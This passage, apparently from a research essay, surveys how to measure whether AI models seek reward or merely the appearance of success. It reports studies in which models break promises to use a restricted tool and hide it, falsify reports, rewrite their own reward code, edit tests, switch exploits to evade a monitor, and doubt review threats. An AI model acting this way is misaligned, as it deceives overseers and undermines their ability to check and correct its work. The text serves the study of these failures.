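- E = (P − D for the unchecked group) − (P − D for the checked group)

Because of the coin toss, each group is the checked one in about half the runs, so any slight difference in difficulty between the groups averages out. The invented results below include a fifth agent that saves effort but admits it.

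| Agent | Checked: done | Checked: presented as done | Unchecked: done | Unchecked: presented as done | E, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken | 80% | 98% | 80% | 98% | 0 |
| Feature-copying | 70% | 100% | 70% | 100% | 0 |
| Trick-using | 75% | 80% | 75% | 80% | 0 |
| Appearance-seeking | 95% | 97% | 55% | 97% | 40 |
| Effort-saving, honest | 95% | 95% | 60% | 62% | 2 |

Completion alone would make the last two agents look almost the same, since both do much less in the unchecked group. Overstatement alone would make the feature-copying agent look worse than the appearance-seeking one in the checked group. Both measures are needed to identify the agent whose report stays equally good while its work declines. The trick-using agent scores zero because it has no trick for a manager who reads the records. If she used the automatic check instead, the agent would change the expected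 number for the checked group, and E would be negative.

The experiment needn't be large. If the difference in overstatement between the two groups varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 40 points, 100 runs give E a standard error of 40/√100 = 4 points. An effect of 40 points would be unmistakable, and one of 10 points would probably be detectable.

The announcement might also tell the agent which offices the manager cares about. In a second version, she could say that one group matters more to her without mentioning checking. If overstatement rises just as much in the other group, the agent is responding to importance, not to the check.

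A third version could separate the agent's effort from its reporting. The manager would announce which group she would examine after the agent had finished the work but just before it wrote the report. Suppose the agent has reconciled six of the ten offices in each group. If it reports six in the group she will examine and all ten in the other, saving effort can't be the reason, because the work was already over when the agent learned where she would look. The agent might still have learned a narrow rule, such as mentioning gaps only where someone has promised to look. To test for that, the researchers could replace the promise with an unfamiliar kind of check, such as a phone call to one office's bookkeeper, and see whether the agent is then honest only about that office.

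## Sensitivity to what the model believes its grader rewards

An announcement about checking works only if the agent believes it, and an agent that suspects it is being tested may not believe it. In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues, at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, published a method that avoids this problem. They change the model's beliefs about its grader through further training, without mentioning judges in the prompt.

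A model that serves the user and a model that serves the grader will write the same code as long as they believe the user and the grader want the same thing. If both believe that the grader likes one style and users like the opposite, their code should differ. How closely a model's output follows what it believes the grader likes therefore measures its reward-seeking, meaning how much its beliefs about the grader guide its behaviour.

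### Implanting two opposed beliefs

The researchers chose three matters of taste in the programming language Python. A programmer can build a list in one expression, called a list comprehension, or step by step in a loop. Text can go in single or double quotation marks. Code can catch errors and carry on, or stop at the first error.

To implant a belief, the researchers describe an invented world in which, for example, OpenAI's graders reward comprehensions. A language model extracts the facts from this description and expands them into about 4,600 documents, such as memos, news articles and textbook chapters. One is the script of a code-review video in which an engineer explains that solutions with comprehensions pass 96% of the graders' quality checks. The researchers then train the model under study to predict the text of these documents, much as in pretraining. The documents describe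 what graders reward but leave out AI models that comply, because the model under study might simply have imitated those models.

In early trials, Højmark and colleagues implanted one belief at a time, but this didn't reveal whom a model was trying to please. They had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, and they gave it documents about a fictional EU law that required comprehensions in code. The model began to write comprehensions, reasoning that the leadership would want its code to comply with EU law. The shift was about equally large whichever authority the documents described. They call this effect belief transfer. It needn't be a quirk of the training, since even a model that cared only about users might reasonably guess that users like what graders reward.

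They therefore implant opposite beliefs in two copies of the model. One copy learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and the other learns the reverse. Each copy gets the same amount of text about the grader as about users. In other pairs of copies, OpenAI's leadership or EU law replaces users as a control, because a model writing code has little reason to care about either.

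The opposed beliefs only prevent the model from inferring the preferences of one party they mention from those of the other. If the documents describe the grader's preferences as contrary to EU law, a model that serves users could still treat the grader's preferences as a guide to what users like. The pairings of the grader with users and with the leadership are therefore better evidence than the pairing with EU law.

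### Calculating the gap

Let G be the grader, D its opponent and f a feature such as comprehensions. The simplest measure is the share of answers with f from the copy that believes G wants f, minus the share from the other copy. Højmark and colleagues mostly use the difference in log-odds:

- gap = logit R(G wants f, D wants not-f) − logit R(G wants not-f, D wants f)

Here R is the share of answers with f, and logit p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). In an invented example, each copy solves 300 problems. The copy that believes the grader rewards comprehensions uses them in 240 answers, and the other copy uses them in 90. The researchers in effect add one answer of each kind to every count, so that a rate of 0% or 100% doesn't produce an infinite result. The shares become 241/302 and 91/302, with logits of ln(241/61) = 1.37 and ln(91/211) = −0.84. The gap is 2.21, so the odds of a comprehension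 are about nine times as high for the first copy as for the second. A model that ignored both the grader's and users' preferences would have a gap of zero, and one that followed users' preferences would have a negative gap.

The measure uses a logarithm because rates can't exceed 100%. If a model already uses comprehensions in 90% of its answers, its rate can rise by only ten points, however sensitive it is to what it believes the grader rewards. A rise from 90% to 99% is a gap of 2.4 in log-odds, slightly larger than the log-odds gap for the 50-point difference in the example.

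### Models trained to please a known party

Nobody knows in advance whom a commercial model is trying to please, so the researchers first tried the method on three model organisms. They put GPT-OSS 120B in workspaces that contained conflicting wishes from users, the grader and OpenAI's leadership, and told it to act for one of these parties. They kept the runs in which it obeyed, rewrote its reasoning so that pleasing that party seemed to be its own aim, and trained a copy of the model on the edited runs.

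On short Python problems, all three organisms favoured the right party. When the grader was set against users, the grader-pleasing model's use of comprehensions differed by 81 percentage points. Across four kinds of coding task and all three features, nearly every average gap had the right sign. The exception was the user-pleasing model, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four kinds of task.

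Højmark and colleagues blame the user-pleasing model rather than the method. Asked directly whom it optimised for, that model named users 82% of the time, while the grader-pleasing model named the grader 99% of the time. The original GPT-OSS already tended to favour the grader, and the reasoning of earlier versions of the user-pleasing model had ranked OpenAI's policies above the user. Training did move the gap towards users on all four kinds of task.

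This is plausible, but the same result would appear if the documents about graders were more convincing than the documents about users. The sign of a single gap is therefore weak evidence about a model. A change in the gap from one version of a model to the next is better evidence, because a fixed bias in the documents would affect both versions.

### Four checkpoints of o3

The main experiment makes this kind of comparison. The researchers took four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training, so none of the checkpoints is the o3 that OpenAI released. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, to cover every combination of feature, pair of parties and direction, and tested the copies on 14 kinds of coding task.

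Averaged over the tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints against each of the three other parties, and the estimated probability of growth was 1.000 in each case. Gaps between two parties other than the grader changed comparatively little, although the gap between users and EU law probably rose too (98%). Greater obedience to whatever the model had read therefore doesn't fully explain the change. The growth was clear on the short Python problems but doubtful on a set of standard programming exercises. On tasks that combined coding with an ethical dilemma, the gap between the grader and users probably shrank.

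The later checkpoints also mentioned the implanted preferences more often in their reasoning, which could have widened the gap by itself. To test this, the researchers recalculated the gaps using only answers whose reasoning recalled a preference correctly. The gaps still grew, but on ten of the 14 kinds of task, at most 1.1% of the earliest checkpoint's answers met this condition, and on several none did.

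A bigger problem is that, on the four kinds of task where the researchers counted, the models' reasoning mentioned the grader's preference but hardly ever those of users, the leadership or EU law. A model that remembers only that graders like single quotation marks isn't knowingly choosing the grader over anyone. It might be using the grader's preference to guess the user's, which is the belief transfer that the opposed beliefs were supposed to prevent.

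One reply is that the checkpoints could usually state both preferences when the researchers asked directly, and a belief can affect an answer without appearing in the reasoning. Another is that selective recall may itself be a symptom of what the researchers were trying to measure, because each of the three organisms best recalled the preferences of the party it had been trained to please. These replies make reward-seeking the more likely explanation, but the contrast doesn't isolate it as well as the design suggests.

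### Breaking a promise

An experiment on honesty tested a more serious conflict between the grader and OpenAI's leadership. To finish a programming task, the model needs a restricted file-editing tool, and to get access it must promise a supervisor that it will never use the tool. One copy of each checkpoint learned from documents that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty. The other copy learned the reverse. The table gives the share of about 300 runs in which the model broke its promise.

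| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In log-odds, the gap is about 0.7 for the early checkpoint and 4.2 for the late one. In one transcript, which the researchers picked as an illustration, the late checkpoint recalled the leadership's rule against broken commitments but expected the grader to fail an unfinished task. It made the promise, used the tool and didn't tell the user. In a different test, where the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying regulatory reports, the late checkpoint's behaviour also depended much more on its beliefs than the early one's did.

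The late checkpoint was already breaking its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents, so learning that the grader rewards completion changed its behavior little. Its behavior changed a great deal when it learned that the grader rewards honesty. The checkpoint may have already assumed that the grader rewarded completion, which would be reasonable after a training run full of tests.

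In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its starting level. Højmark and colleagues suspect that so much text about honesty makes any model more honest. Both copies were trained on such text, so this side effect can't easily explain the difference between them, but it shows that the training did more than implant the intended beliefs.

### Models trained to hack

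The researchers also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to hack, apparently the same GPT-OSS and Kimi models whose cheating varied widely across tasks. The difference in the use of comprehensions on short Python problems, averaged over the grader's three opponents, was as follows.

| Model | Before training to hack | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

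Højmark and colleagues conclude that the models had acquired a broad tendency to satisfy the grader. The implanted documents didn't mention the exploits either model had learned, and learning tricks for passing tests wouldn't obviously make a model follow a grader's preferences about lists. The evidence for this conclusion is good for GPT-OSS, at least on coding tasks, but much weaker for Kimi, whose gaps were small or negative on the promise-breaking task, where the researchers also scored code style. This difference fits Redwood's independent impression that the training had a stronger effect on GPT-OSS.

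When the researchers merely asked the GPT-OSS hacker which style a party preferred, 24% of its answers to one set of questions were unusable, typically because it tried to look the answer up in a code repository, on the web or in some other source that didn't exist. The researchers attribute this to a habit of searching for information about the grader.

### Limits and objections

The evidence for the rise in reward-seeking comes from a single training run of one model family, and most of the tasks were short and simple. Greenblatt's complaints are about tasks that last for hours, and the researchers suspect that models recall implanted beliefs less reliably in complicated settings.

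The conclusions are about the original models, but the experiments can test only copies that have been trained further, and this training can disturb the trait being measured. Before training on the documents, the three model organisms acted for their own party in about 70% of test scenarios. Afterwards they did so in only 37–46%, though still far more often than for either of the other parties.

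A gap near zero in a new model may mean either that the model is not reward-seeking or that the implanted beliefs did not take hold. The researchers had to revise their documents and training method many times before the beliefs reliably affected behaviour. On the promise-breaking task, for example, Kimi mentioned the implanted preference about error handling in only about 1% of its reasoning, and it almost never wrote code that caught errors, regardless of what it had been trained to believe anyone wanted.

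A commenter on the study suggested a more modest explanation for the o3 result. Coding tasks contain unusually clear signs of grading, and reinforcement learning might strengthen the link between these signs and what the model had already learned about exams. A later checkpoint could then associate writing code with graders. The researchers consider a similar possibility and propose setting the grader against Python's official style guide, which is at least as closely connected with code, but they haven't run that experiment. They point out that the gap also grew on tasks about sabotage and falsified records, though the models had to write code in those too.

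The same commenter expected safety training to make the leadership's wishes count for more, and thought a strict company policy on quotation marks was a strange thing for a model to believe in. The first point is a good reason not to apply the o3 figures to released models. But GPT-OSS, a released model that had been through safety training, leaned towards the grader before anyone taught it to hack. On the second point, the researchers had the early and late checkpoints rate the documents for realism. The late checkpoint rated them slightly lower for every party, so growing disbelief in the leadership's policy probably doesn't explain the trend.

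The method may also stop working as models improve. The researchers searched about 80,000 answers for signs that a model suspected the implanted facts were false, and their manual review found one. The search could find only doubts that the models wrote down. One of the researchers thinks that developers could probably train even current models to notice false documents, and that the method benefits from nobody having tried.

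### Telling the model instead

Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would take much less work. Højmark and colleagues tried this on the short Python problems. Both the early and the late checkpoint moved towards whatever the grader was said to prefer, but the late one did not consistently move further. When the statement was in the user's message, the difference in the grader's favour rose from 56 points at the early checkpoint to 69 at the late one when the grader was compared with users, but fell from 50 to 48 when it was compared with the leadership. When the statement was in the system or developer instructions, the early checkpoint had the larger differences.

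Such results can be fragile. With the statement in the user's message, GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model that had been through safety training, favoured the grader by 19 and 40 points against the two opponents. After the researchers added a short tag hinting at a subtle bug, the figures fell to −9 and −5. In some transcripts, the model considered whether the conflict was a trap and chose against the grader for that reason. A model that does this may still be trying to please whatever grader it imagines is running the test.

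The researchers conclude that prompts can detect reward-seeking but can't rank models by it. They believe the late checkpoint's reasoning about evaluations distorted its answers, and they found it worse at following instructions in general. However, the o3 checkpoints rarely defied the stated grader openly. The case for distrusting the prompts rests partly on the expectation that reward-seeking grows with training, because the implanted beliefs show that rise and the prompts don't. Someone without that expectation could fairly count the disagreement against both methods. The better argument for the implanted beliefs is that their result survived several changes in the analysis, whereas a one-line tag could reverse the result from a prompt.

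In Redwood Research's "honest tests", a developer offers a model real control over its own training to see whether it maximises its reward. These tests also depend on what the developer tells the model, which in this case is true, but the model may still suspect that the developer will step in as soon as it misbehaves and train the behaviour away. Developers could try to earn a reputation for honesty, or train their models to be more trusting, but Redwood isn't confident that either would work.

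Training against models that fail the test could make things worse. A reward-seeker might learn to disbelieve the offer, or the training might favour a model that passes because it wants lasting influence and will give up reward now to keep it. Implanting beliefs by training on invented documents doesn't require the model to trust anyone, but a model that found out its developer does this would have one more reason to doubt an honest offer.

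### From quotation marks to the look of success

If the late o3 checkpoint does follow whatever it believes the grader rewards, then it is reward-seeking on these tasks. This would support the possibility, which nostalgebraist rejected for Claude Opus, that a model aims to please its training graders rather than its user.

This sensitivity doesn't yet make the checkpoint appearance-seeking. Single quotation marks don't make a program look more finished than it is, and a program that suits the grader's taste can also work perfectly. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, their shorter account of the study, that if the grader is flawed, such a model can pursue what looks correct instead of what is correct. The prediction is sensible, but choices of style can't test it. The broken promises come closer because the model hides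 how it did the work, but the work itself may be sound.

The 9% figure counts slightly against appearance-seeking. When the late checkpoint believed that the grader rewarded an honest admission of failure, it rarely broke its promise, even though keeping it left the task undone. This fits seeking approval better than seeking to look successful, unless the documents taught the checkpoint to treat honesty as success.

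Researchers could use the retailer's failed repair to distinguish reward-seeking from appearance-seeking. Suppose some of the missing records can't be recovered, and researchers implant one of two pairs of beliefs in the agent before it writes its report.

| Implanted beliefs | Agent that serves users | Reward-seeking agent | Appearance-seeking agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graders reward claims of completion; users want to hear about failures | Admits the failure | Claims completion | Claims completion |
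| Graders reward admissions of failure; users want only good news | Claims completion | Admits the failure | Claims completion |

The appearance-seeking agent makes the same claim in both cases, so its gap is zero. A feature-copying agent that always sends a ticked-off list would also have a gap of zero. To tell the two apart, the researchers would have to keep the reward for a completed repair the same and change what the agent believes graders can see. One copy of the agent might learn that graders read only the report, and another that they also look at the dashboard. The feature-copying agent would send its list in either case, but the appearance-seeking agent would fill in the missing figures only if it believed someone would look at the dashboard.

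## Persistence after the proxy is repaired

If a faulty grader taught a model to misreport its work, it seems natural to fix the grader and see whether the misreporting stops. Proxy error appears to predict that it will stop, and a general tendency to seek the look of success appears to predict that it won't. But a developer can fix a grader in three ways, and the predictions differ for each:

- Swapping the grader: the developer leaves the model as it is and scores its work correctly from now on.
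- Retraining: the developer continues the model's training with the correct grader.
- Starting over: the developer goes back to the pretrained model and trains it with correct scores throughout.

### What the four agents would do

Suppose the retailer's four agents learned their work under a grader that ran the automatic check and skimmed the final report. The correct grader compares the loaded records with the offices' own books and deducts marks for every false claim.

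| Agent | Grader swapped, agent not told | Retrained, then given a judge who checks less | Started over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken | Makes the same mistakes | Makes fewer mistakes on tasks like the retraining ones | Still errs where its knowledge runs out |
| Feature-copying | Sends the same ticked-off list | Sends it only on kinds of task that retraining didn't cover | Probably never learns the list |
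| Trick-using | Changes the expected number, and now scores badly | Keeps only the exploits that retraining gave it no chance to use | Learns few exploits or none |
| Appearance-seeking | Fakes whatever it expects the judge to look at | Fakes again, in a way that suits the new judge | Could still develop |

Swapping the grader doesn't change the agent's weights, so an agent that doesn't know about the swap behaves as before. If the developer tells the agent about the swap, the test becomes an experiment on announced checks.

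Retraining makes all four agents behave better on the retraining tasks, but the appearance-seeking agent improves because it can look successful to a correct grader only by succeeding. Its tendency to seek the appearance of success therefore doesn't lower its scores, so the scores create no pressure to remove the tendency in training. It would show again only with a judge who checks less.

Retraining from scratch with the repaired proxy tests whether the faulty scores were necessary to produce the behaviour. It can't show what the original model had learned, because it produces a different model.

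### Why persistence proves little

A habit persists without reward until training changes the weights, and retraining may not reach every situation in which the habit appears. Suppose a model overstates its results in 40% of tasks, whether coding, research or correspondence. The developer retrains it on coding alone, and overstatement falls to 2% there but stays at 40% elsewhere. Across an equal mix of the three, the rate is still about 27%, so it would be true to report that most of the problem survived retraining. But the model may just have three separate habits, of which retraining corrected one.

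The repair may also be incomplete. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes an audit in which three leading models searched for exploits in 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks. In one widely used benchmark, Terminal Bench 2.0, they found exploits in 47 of 89 tasks. Some tasks had several exploits, so blocking one could leave others open. If a model keeps cheating after such a repair, the grader may still be rewarding cheating.

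In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks that could be gamed in increasingly serious ways, from flattering a user's political views to editing a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. They then gave it access to the code that calculated its own reward, which it had never encountered in training. It rewrote that code to raise its reward in 45 of 32,768 attempts, whereas a model without the earlier training never did so in 100,000. When the researchers retrained the model not to game the easier tasks, it tampered with its reward less often but didn't stop.

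The drop in tampering after the model was retrained not to flatter is more informative than the tampering that remained. The retraining didn't target tampering, so the two behaviors must have had something in common that it weakened. If the model had learned only a list of unrelated exploits, correcting the flattery wouldn't have reduced the tampering. The remaining cases fit almost any explanation, and the original rate was only about 0.14%, so it is hard to measure how much of the tendency survived.

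In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues, also at Anthropic, found that more misbehaviour remained after safety training in a model that had begun to misbehave more widely after learning to hack coding tasks. The training was based on people's preferences and used prompts that resembled ordinary chat. The misbehaviour disappeared from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the effect remained on some agentic tests, where the model acts through tools over many steps, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) note in *Conditional misalignment*.

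More varied safety training was an effective remedy, which favours the simpler explanation that chat training didn't carry over to agentic work. The behaviour also looks like that of a model that has learned to behave well when tested.

MacDiarmid and colleagues tested another remedy, inoculation prompting, which leaves the grader unrepaired. The training prompt states that hacking is acceptable. The model still learns to hack, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. Two models can therefore use the same exploits in training and later differ greatly in their wider misbehaviour, depending on whether the prompt presented those exploits as acceptable. Measuring only how long the hacking persists wouldn't reveal that difference.

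### Closing one exploit and watching for another

A more revealing test is to close off one false sign of success and see whether the model turns to another. If the retailer locks the settings file, a trick-using agent with no other suitable exploit has to do the work or admit that it failed, whereas an appearance-seeking agent turns to the manager's dashboard.

Something like this happens readily in training. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave a model arithmetic puzzles in which it had to reach a target using each of several numbers once. The model returned its solution and the test that checked it. It could cheat by writing a test that always passed, deleting the rule about using each number once, or substituting an easier puzzle. An automatic monitor caught only the always-passing tests.

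At first, the model deleted the rule in 1.6% of its attempts. The researchers then trained it with a penalty for whatever the monitor caught. The always-passing tests disappeared, but the model now deleted the rule in about 26% of attempts, and a developer who relied on the monitor would have thought the cheating had stopped.

The switch doesn't require a determined model, although it looks like determination. The researchers also saw it in a model with only 135 million parameters, which answered questions such as what colour a banana is. The model earned a small bonus for adding "actually", "exactly", "quite" or "indeed", and the monitor detected all of these except "indeed". With the other three penalised, the model settled on saying "indeed" every time. It is hard to believe that this model had any concept of a judge, and training strengthened whichever word still earned the bonus.

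A different use of the same monitor supports this reading. Ward and colleagues added two sets of new neurons to the puzzle-solving model, let the attempts that the monitor caught update only one set, and deleted that set after training. The monitor no longer affected the reward, so the model gained nothing by evading it. Cheating of every kind fell to nearly zero, and deleting the rule never became common, which suggests that the penalty had produced the switch.

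Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) compare a model in training with one with fixed weights more directly in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. They built simulated systems of rules, including 32 based on real regulations, in which they restored loopholes that lawmakers or regulators had closed. A model proposed strategies to raise its score, and after each successful exploit, a rule against it was added to the model's prompt. The table shows the share of the historical loopholes that each method rediscovered with the same number of attempts.

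| Method | Loopholes rediscovered |
|---|---|
| Weights updated by training, with the growing list of prohibitions | 61% |
| Fixed weights, with the growing list | 43% |
| Fixed weights, many independent attempts and no list | 54% |

Telling the model with frozen weights which exploits were closed didn't help it find more of the others. The researchers conclude that weight updates keep the search going. Their reward also strongly encouraged the model to replace prohibited strategies, because a strategy that broke a prohibition scored zero and one that beat the previous best earned a bonus. As training went on, some strategies kept the same exploit and changed only their wording to fit the new rules. This resembles appearance-seeking, but the training rewarded it directly.

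Switching to another exploit after one is closed is therefore much better evidence of a disposition when the model's weights stay fixed. Zhong and colleagues kept the weights fixed and closed one exploit by making their contradictory tests read-only. Claude Opus 4.1 could still cheat in other ways, but it cheated far less. A specific tendency to edit tests explains this drop better than a general drive to pass them.

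GPT-5 and o3 are harder to judge. Each of four methods accounted for more than 14% of their cheating, so any cheating that continued could have come from methods they already used. The experiment also counted only cheating that passed the tests, and the researchers undid any edits to the tests before scoring, so it would not have counted a model's failed attempts to cheat by editing them.

A better measure would compare the other kinds of cheating before and after the closure. Let p be the share of runs in which a model uses exploit A while it is open. Let q₀ be the share in which it cheats in some other way while A is open, and q₁ the share after A closes. The rate of substitution is

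- s = (q₁ − q₀) / p

Suppose p is 60% and q₀ is 5%. If q₁ is also 5%, then s = 0, and the runs that would have used A ended in honest work or visible failure. If q₁ is 35%, then s = 0.5, so the model replaced half of its cheating through A with other cheating. The researchers would have to make sure the model knows A is closed, and count failed attempts to cheat as well as successful ones.

A high s could still come from a trick-using agent with a backup exploit. It would be stronger evidence of appearance-seeking if the replacement behaviour had never earned reward in training and suited something new about the judge. For example, the manager might start using a map of office sales instead of her dashboard, and the agent might colour in the missing office.

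### When the cheating disappears

Cheating can stop for a while without any repair. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two small models on programming problems and let them rewrite the function that tested their code. In the first ten or so training steps, the models often rewrote the function but kept real checks that their own programs couldn't pass. For about the next 15 steps, they mostly tried to solve the problems. Then they began rewriting the function again, replacing the checks with lines that only printed a message. This form of cheating soon dominated.

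Someone who tested either model at step 20 might have concluded that it had given up cheating. The cheating came back because the models earned too little reward from honest solutions. On easier problems, one model kept finding solutions and never returned to cheating, but the other solved fewer and did return to it. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update, both models went back to cheating sooner. The absence of cheating on tasks a model can do is therefore weak evidence of how it would behave on tasks it can't. The same is true after a repair, since retraining usually improves a model's skills too.

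A tendency may also persist but appear only when particular cues are present. Dubiński and colleagues studied this using emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes a model give harmful or extreme answers to unrelated questions. They tried several ways of preventing it, then asked the same questions with and without some feature of the bad training data in the prompt, such as a request to format the answer as Python code.

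| Training | Model | Bad answers, ordinary prompt | Bad answers, prompt with a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| One recipe in five is a poisonous fish dish, the rest are harmless | GPT-4o | 0% | 8.7% on the question about a fishing trip |
| One example in five is insecure code, the rest are good chat answers | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Insecure code first, then 10,000 good chat answers | GPT-4o | near 0% | 0.41% |
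| Insecure code that users had requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | near 0% | 7.1% |

The third of these is the closest to retraining after a repair, and its result is the least alarming. The cue raised the rate about tenfold, but only to 0.41%, so training on good examples afterwards removed nearly all of the tendency. Mixing good examples in with the bad ones mostly hid the tendency, and a company that trains on a hundred sound graders and a few faulty ones is doing something closer to mixing.

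Some unwanted behavior also persisted after inoculation prompting. Researchers trained a model on insecure code under an instruction that called the model malicious and evil. Without the instruction, the model behaved well, but prompts such as "You are a direct, honest assistant" brought bad answers back. In another experiment, a prompt telling the model never to do the unwanted thing could cause the model to do it.

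These experiments used supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate given answers. The effect weakened when the researchers made the training more like reinforcement learning. When they repeated the exact inoculation prompt, GPT-4.1 gave bad answers 11.6% of the time if it had been trained on its own answers, compared with 21.6% if it had been trained on another model's. Adding written reasoning to DeepSeek-V3.1's training answers reduced its rate of bad answers from 18.4% to 3.1%. Dubiński and colleagues think such differences may partly explain why inoculation worked so well for MacDiarmid and colleagues.

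None of this work measured appearance-seeking, but it affects how to test for it. A developer who has retrained a coding agent should give it hard jobs that resemble those where falsely reporting success used to be rewarded, including in prompt layout. If the agent goes back to overstating its success only on those jobs, a habit tied to old cues is enough to explain it. Outsiders, who don't know what the faulty graders rewarded, would have to guess the cues.

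### Correct scores from the beginning

Retraining a system from scratch on a repaired reward often works in simple simulations. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that controllers trained this way performed almost as well as possible at managing traffic, blood glucose and a pandemic. But the glucose controller performed worse when it was trained for much longer than the researchers had trained controllers while repairing the reward. A repaired reward may be correct for everything a system has tried so far but wrong for behavior it tries later.

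Even rewards that stay correct don't determine what a system will pursue, as the CoinRun agents showed and *Goal Misgeneralization* argues more generally. In those cases, the systems faced circumstances that differed from training. In August 2025, three researchers posting as ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout reported in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* that a model cheated more after being trained only on honest answers, even though the test problems were of exactly the same kind as the training problems.

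Each problem was a short programming exercise with test cases, one of which was wrong. The researchers told GPT-4o-mini to pass the tests even if it had to write special code for the incorrect ones. It wrote such code in 28% of its answers. They sampled ten answers to each problem and selected honest ones. They removed any remaining hacks with an AI judge and then by inspecting the answers themselves, which caught two or three that the judge had missed. They then trained the model on the 146 honest answers without the instruction to pass the tests. When they left the instruction in, the same kind of training reduced cheating.

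The likely cause is the reasoning that came with the answers. In half of it the model mentioned the test cases, in 32% it stated an intention to pass them, and in 20% it noticed that one was wrong. In one example, the model considered writing special code to get around the incorrect tests and then solved the problem properly. Training on this reasoning taught the model to think about passing tests unprompted, and on new problems it sometimes acted on the thought. The effect depended on how much the model cheated before training. Cheating rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated a lot to begin with. In every model it ended higher than after training with the instruction left in.

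The paper's title slightly overstates its result. The labels on the final answers were perfect, but the answers came from a model instructed to cheat, and the researchers say this is almost certainly not why leading models hack. They also didn't train a model on the answers without the reasoning, which would have shown more clearly where the effect came from. The result is still a reason for caution when interpreting a model retrained from scratch on correct scores. If that model cheats, the cause may be a general tendency to seek the appearance of success, or it may be a habit of thinking about tests.

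### Whether safety training undid the tendency in o3

Researchers compared versions of OpenAI's o3 from before and after the company's own attempt at repair. They built a toy test that gives a model a direct instruction and a hint that the grader will reward an odd number instead. They ran it on an early and a late checkpoint from o3's capability training, both from before any safety training, and on the o3 that OpenAI released.

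The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than either of the others, however the researchers worded the instruction. It did so even when the hint was in a programming language famous for being almost unreadable, which it decoded by reasoning alone. It still sometimes followed the hint when told that doing so would be misaligned, or that people would review its reasoning whenever it did. In some runs it decided that the threat of review was a bluff. A model that mainly sought to look good to whoever examined its work should have taken the review more seriously, so the late checkpoint seems closer to reward-seeking than to appearance-seeking.

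The lower rate in the released model might mean that safety training undid the tendency or only masked it. One researcher, discussing the results, argued that training had mostly undone it. He doubted that OpenAI had trained o3 on anything like the toy test, so he thought its improvement there probably reflected a real change rather than a better grasp of how to hack unnoticed.

One of the people who had run the test disagreed. In his view, o3 behaved well partly because it had also become better at recognising situations designed to catch reward hacking. The released o3 still hacked rewards in ordinary use, so the repair was incomplete even in its visible behaviour. He thought the tendency was "definitely not completely undone", and that the biggest open question was how much of it had been undone and how much masked. He was confident that recognising the test affected o3's choices here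 too, because o3 often discussed at length in its reasoning whether it was being tested. But he hadn't yet tested this by changing the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changed.

The two positions differ less than they seem to, since a repair can mostly work and still leave some of the problem behavior in place. The released model's continued hacking is the strongest evidence that some remains, though it could consist of separate habits that safety training didn't address. The evidence for masking is weaker as long as it depends on reading the model's reasoning, because that reasoning can include a reference to a possible test without this changing what the model does.

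OpenAI has also seen reasoning about the reward process increase when models received more capability training after safety training. The old tendency may have persisted through safety training without showing, or the additional capability training may have created it anew, since the same kind of training had produced it before.

How quickly hint-following returns would help distinguish these possibilities. After safety training, the researchers could repeat the original capability training on the repaired model and on an equally capable model that has never followed such hints, then count the steps each takes to reach a 50% hint-following rate. If the repaired model needs 100 steps and the comparison model needs 900, safety training probably left much of the tendency in place. If both need about 900, safety training probably removed it.

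## Predictive power beyond the training distribution

Counting the training steps until a repaired model follows hints again is a good test because we can say beforehand what to expect if the tendency was masked and what to expect if it was removed. Advance prediction can also serve as a criterion for attributing a disposition. We are justified in saying that a model seeks the look of success if that description predicts its behaviour in new circumstances better than rival descriptions do, and if we wrote down all the predictions before seeing the results. The circumstances have to be new because all the descriptions fit the training record.

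### Goals as tools of prediction

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, distinguishes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. In the physical stance, we work from what the thing is made of and the laws of physics, which is how a cook predicts what will happen to a pot left on the burner. In the design stance, we assume that the thing will work as its designer intended, which is enough to predict when an alarm clock will ring. In the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, then predict that it will act to get what it wants.

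The design stance predicts that the agent will honestly try to repair the retailer's data pipeline, because its developer built it to do that. If the agent wants the job to look finished and believes that the manager reads only her dashboard, the intentional stance predicts that it will fill in the dashboard instead.

Dennett holds that a system really has beliefs if the intentional strategy yields many reliable predictions of its behaviour. He thinks whether a system has beliefs is an objective matter, but one we can confirm only by seeing how well the strategy works. He applies this view very generously. His examples include a thermostat that turns off the boiler when it "believes" the room is warm enough, and an electrician's explanation that lightning wants to find the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked.

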